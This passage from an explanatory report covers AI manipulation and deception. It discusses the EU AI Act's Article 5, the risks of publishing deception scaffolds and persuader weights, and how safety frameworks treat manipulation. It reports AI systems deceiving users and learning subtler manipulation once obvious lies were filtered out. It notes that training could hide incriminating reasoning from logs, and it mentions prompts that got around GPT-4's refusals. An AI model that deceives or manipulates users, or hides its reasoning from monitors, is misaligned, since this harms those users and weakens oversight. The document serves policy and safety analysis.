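When screening removed the booking assistant's obvious lies from its training data, the assistant learned a subtler way to steer users. Similarly, training a model not to write suspicious inferences could remove the incriminating sentences from its logs but leave its behavior unchanged.

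### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

European law restricts some uses of a user model, but not user modeling itself. Since February 2, 2025, two provisions in Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act have prohibited selling, deploying or using certain AI systems.

Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system's objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

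Point (b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here, too, the system's objective or effect must be to materially distort behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But point (b) doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

A company can't defend itself just by saying that it meant no harm, because either an objective or an effect is enough. The Act's recitals confirm that intent to cause significant harm is not necessary. It is still arguable whether "purposefully" in point (a) covers a system like the therapy chatbot, which learned to manipulate people though nobody designed it to.

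If a company deployed that chatbot and it encouraged a user's drug habit, the harm would probably be significant enough for point (a). Point (b) would be harder to apply because its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include gullibility or dependence on a chatbot. It would apply more clearly if the system exploited a user's disability or poverty. The booking assistant's lies are deceptive, but a missed holiday may not count as significant harm. Most sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user about the Great Wall, would also fall outside both points because it does little harm.

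The hardest part may be proving that the system distorted someone's behavior. The results of Akbulut and colleagues showed that counting manipulative phrases won't establish this, but stored notes could be better evidence. If an assistant recorded that a user was afraid of losing her home and then recommended an expensive loan, the note would help show that the assistant exploited her economic situation. An assistant that made the same inference only in its activations would leave no such record.

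## Publishing scaffolds that can serve deceivers

Article 5 applies to companies that sell, deploy or use manipulative systems. Researchers who build a scaffold for misleading opponents in a game or debate largely decide for themselves how much of it to publish. Five of the projects described earlier made quite different choices:

| Project | Public material | Stated risk or purpose | Safeguard or advice |
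|---|---|---|---|
| ReCon (2023) | Prompts | People could use it to refine deceptive techniques | Appeal to users to apply it ethically |
| Suspicion-Agent (2023) | Code, prompts and game records | Others can examine GPT-4 agents and fine-tune smaller models | No limits on access |
| ToMA (2025) | Code, training data and models | Social media bots, political persuasion and scams | Identify the system as AI, and avoid human names and avatars |
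| ToMAP (2026) | Code | People could manipulate opinions or spread misinformation | Promise of a controlled release of the models, with a usage guideline |
| Triadic Werewolf (2026) | Learning loop, prompts, game logs and lesson files | The loop could help write deceptive prompts outside a game | Caution against reuse as a deception scaffold |

Wang and colleagues concede that ReCon could help deceivers, but reply that it helped the good side more, since the evil side won less often when both sides used it. The most likely misuse is a scammer using the scaffold on a victim who doesn't have it, which is the one combination they didn't test.

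Han and colleagues make the most detailed promises about ToMAP. They say experts will check the model for unintended persuasive effects, and that people should know when an AI is persuading them and be able to opt out. They also discourage experiments that hide the AI's identity, because these could change people's opinions irreversibly. But the training code is already public, so a controlled release can limit access only to the trained weights.

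Hwang and colleagues published ToMA's models as well as its code. Their advice to avoid human names and avatars is sensible for a tutoring company, but a scammer would ignore it, along with the appeals that accompany ReCon and *Triadic Werewolf*. Of the safeguards in the table, only a controlled release could stop someone who won't follow advice.

### What a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the extra harm people can do with it, compared with what they could do using whatever else is available. Let N be the number of attempts at deception, p the chance that each succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. With the subscript 1 for the world with the release and 0 for the world without it, the extra harm is

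h × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) = h × [N₀(p₁ − p₀) + p₁(N₁ − N₀)]

The first term in the square brackets is the effect of better deception, and the second is the effect of more attempts. Suppose a scammer holds 1,000 conversations a day and deceives 10 people, a success rate of 1%. A scaffold that raises the rate to 1.2% adds two victims a day. If it also automates the work, letting the scammer hold 10,000 conversations a day, it adds another 108. A release can therefore be dangerous mainly because it reduces the work needed to deceive people.

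The comparison depends on what the scammer already has. If an ordinary chatbot can hold the 10,000 conversations, the scaffold adds only 20 victims, all from its higher success rate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, includes a similar test. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company considers its own model unlikely to add much risk. One problem is that the first developer to release a poorly protected model lowers the standard for everyone else.

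### Prompts and code

Keeping the exact wording of ReCon's prompts secret would achieve little, because anyone who has read how its steps work can easily write similar prompts.

Newer models may not need the prompt either. ReCon made much less difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash than it had in tests in 2023, and the AI systems that were more persuasive than professional canvassers had no scaffold for modeling the other person. A fixed format did make o1-preview far better at MindGames, but only against a program.

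Akbulut and colleagues compared telling a model to use manipulative cues on people with giving it only a covert goal. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained at least one manipulative cue under the first prompt, compared with 8.8% under the second. Yet the two prompts did not differ significantly in their effect on participants' beliefs or behavior.

The results differed for the other topics. The manipulative prompt strengthened existing beliefs in more participants than the covert goal alone did in the investment task, and it made more of them switch sides in the health task. A published prompt might therefore help a deceiver in some settings and not in others. Part of the difference could come from the covert-goal prompt, which told the model not to deceive anyone. Neither prompt was a modeling scaffold. The manipulative one listed tactics such as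 appeals to fear and false promises.

Some prompts are risky because they get around a model's refusals, as the Avalon prompts did with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious users could keep the logic of such prompts and change the scenario. A researcher who finds such a weakness can tell the model's developer before publishing it, as security researchers do with software flaws.

Code takes more work to replace, but much of the code in these projects is specific to a game. Suspicion-Agent's observation interpreter needs written rules for turning card-game data into sentences, and those rules would be useless in a phone scam. Mittal's learning loop is more general because it just adds lessons to a file after each game, but a competent programmer could probably rebuild it in a day.

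The loop is valuable because of feedback, which a scammer gets whenever a victim pays or hangs up. Mittal points out that DeepSeek-V3.1 derived its subtler lessons from its own games, so a misuser with access to that model could get similar ones without the released files. The released lessons are also about getting voted out for looking suspicious, and few scammers want to look suspicious.

ToMA's code includes the search that compares hypotheses about what the characters think. More search brought only small and irregular gains. On the hardest scenarios, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 4.01 with two hypotheses, 4.17 with three and 4.11 with four. Simulating six turns instead of four raised the score to 4.24, but with eight turns it was 4.06.

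These scores are higher when conversations go well for both characters, so they don't show how much a deceiver would gain from more search. Someone misusing the code could make a small edit so that it selects conversations for the agent's success alone. This might make the agent more selfish, but nobody has tested whether it would also make the agent more deceptive.

### Datasets and trained weights

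The risk from a dataset of successful deceptions depends on who was deceived. Anyone can produce records of models deceiving other models by running more games, and training a model to imitate them may not make it much better at deception. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their persuaders on conversations in which the untrained versions had moved the listener toward the claim. This raised the average change in agreement by less than one point for either persuader, while reinforcement learning raised it much more.

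These examples came from weak persuaders, and examples from better ones might teach more. Records of scammers deceiving real people would be much harder to replace, because they show what works on people and a model can't generate them reliably. They would also expose the victims' private lives. None of the five projects released such records.

Trained weights are the most convenient for a misuser because they can run on the misuser's own computer, where no company can refuse a request, monitor the conversations or close the account. The ToMAP persuaders have only 3 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

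Even so, ToMAP's Qwen persuader would add little to what is already available. It moved listeners by an average of 17.48 points, while Google's Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, moved the same listeners by 17.27 without any training in persuasion. The Qwen persuader's main advantage is that it is much smaller and therefore cheaper to run. The Llama persuader is a greater concern because it moved listeners by 24.35 points. All these listeners were language models, so the ranking could be different with people.

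Withholding these weights would also protect less than it seems to, because the code, base models and debate topics are public. Someone with enough skill and computing time could train a similar persuader for misuse. ToMA's public models seem less worrying because they learned from conversations that served both characters' goals, and because they tended to accommodate their partners.

### Arguments for openness and restraint

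Mittal argues that nobody can measure or reduce deceptive behavior without first eliciting and describing it. On this view, publishing the loop, the prompts and the lessons lets other people audit what the models learned. Guo and colleagues similarly wanted others to scrutinize what GPT-4 agents can do.

Open publication has already helped correct earlier claims. Zhang and colleagues, and later Rahimirad and colleagues, could run ReCon against other agents, and Rahimirad and colleagues' results cast doubt on the claim that ReCon mainly helps honest players. Published game logs could settle other questions, such as why ReCon's reported win rates for good and evil add up to only 90%. Detectors also need examples of deception to learn from, and Saad and colleagues had to generate thousands of statements to train theirs.

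The first argument for restraint in publishing is that scaffolds could be used for the bots, political persuasion and scams that Hwang and colleagues worry about. These all become more profitable when a program can hold thousands of conversations at once. Han and colleagues also fear irreversible changes in opinion, but that fear has less support, since most of the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded months later. Scam victims, however, don't get their money back even after they stop believing the scammer.

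Another worry is that methods developed in games will work on people. Mittal warns that the learning loop could produce deceptive prompts for use elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that the methods would transfer imperfectly. ReCon's players spoke far more formally than people do, and when Wang and colleagues prompted them to sound human, their success rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%. It fell to 70.0% when they also had to think in a human style. If these rates come from about 20 games each, as seems likely, the drop is only a few games. A method that fails in a game may also still work on people. For example, o3 persuaded people with messages that would rarely have worked on the program in MindGames.

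Researchers may also underestimate what others will do with their work. Google DeepMind acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. Builders usually stop improving a scaffold when they publish it, but a scammer who makes money from it has a strong reason to keep improving it. The builders also can't withdraw the scaffold once others have copied it.

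The case for openness seems stronger for prompts and game code, which are easy to rebuild and useful for checking results. The case for restraint is stronger for the weights of models that have proved persuasive with people and for records of real victims.

### Ways to limit the risk

The easiest improvement is to report results separately for deceivers and their targets. Researchers should also test a deceiver with the scaffold against a target without it. These results would show whom the scaffold benefits and give almost no help to someone who wants to misuse it. Reporting them doesn't prevent misuse, but without them researchers have little basis for claiming that releasing a scaffold helps targets more than deceivers.

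Testing a scaffold on people before release would be more informative but much more expensive. If a persuader changes 30% of people's minds without the scaffold and 35% with it, a study would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study that large is hard to justify for a prompt that anyone could rewrite, but reasonable for a model trained specifically to persuade people.

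Even a large study would leave gaps in the evidence. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between their results in India and those in Britain and the United States. A scaffold that seems harmless in one country might therefore be effective at manipulating people in another. The researchers also couldn't ethically cause real harm, so they used fictional investment funds and food supplements and looked for smaller effects on beliefs and spending.

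A research group can also publish its methods and withhold the weights. It can still share the weights with researchers it trusts or release them publicly later, but it can't take them back after a public release. Withholding them protects against misuse only as long as retraining is difficult, and honest researchers without access face the same difficulty as misusers. If a persuader turned out to be dangerous, the group might also need to withhold the part of the training code that rewards persuasion, or any data that others could not easily replace.

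A detector released with a scaffold may not be as good at catching deception as the scaffold is at producing it. The detector trained by Saad and colleagues lost most of its improvement when it judged games between people. Misusers can also run their messages through a public detector and send only those that pass. A detector is worth publishing even on its own, but it doesn't justify releasing persuasive weights. Keeping some of its test data private would at least make it easier to notice when deceivers have adapted to the detector.

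### Manipulation in current safety frameworks

AI companies face a related decision about whole models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model that reaches this threshold could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory" in March.

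The version of the framework published on April 17, 2026 still lists manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It adds lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks, though not for manipulation. When Google DeepMind tests a model, it tries to include the scaffolds that other people are likely to build around the model, so published scaffolds can make these tests more realistic.

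If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally. The company also has to protect the weights adequately, unless it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks, so the framework doesn't automatically rule out publishing the weights of a highly manipulative model. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

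OpenAI moved in the opposite direction by dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, the highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed the category when it took effect that April, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had reached "medium" risk on it. Persuasion also isn't among the less developed risks that OpenAI still studies under the framework.

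OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. It reasoned that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI is still responsible, even though society may have to deal with many aspects of persuasion.

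These other measures can restrict what customers do with OpenAI's products, but unlike a tracked category, they set no level of persuasive ability at which the company must add safeguards or delay a release. Fortune (2025) also reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests matter for persuasion because further training can make a model considerably more persuasive, as Han and colleagues showed. OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

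The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives manipulation more weight. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. A signatory that can't reduce such a risk to an acceptable level is expected to restrict, withdraw or not release the model.

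Akbulut and colleagues say that the code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also count attempts at manipulation. Developers can observe attempts before anyone suffers harm, and small harms to many individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

The chapter on safety and security would almost certainly not apply to a persuader as small as ToMAP's. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per training token, a 3-billion-parameter model would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach that. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but the presumption depends on the amount of computation used in training, not on how well a model persuades.
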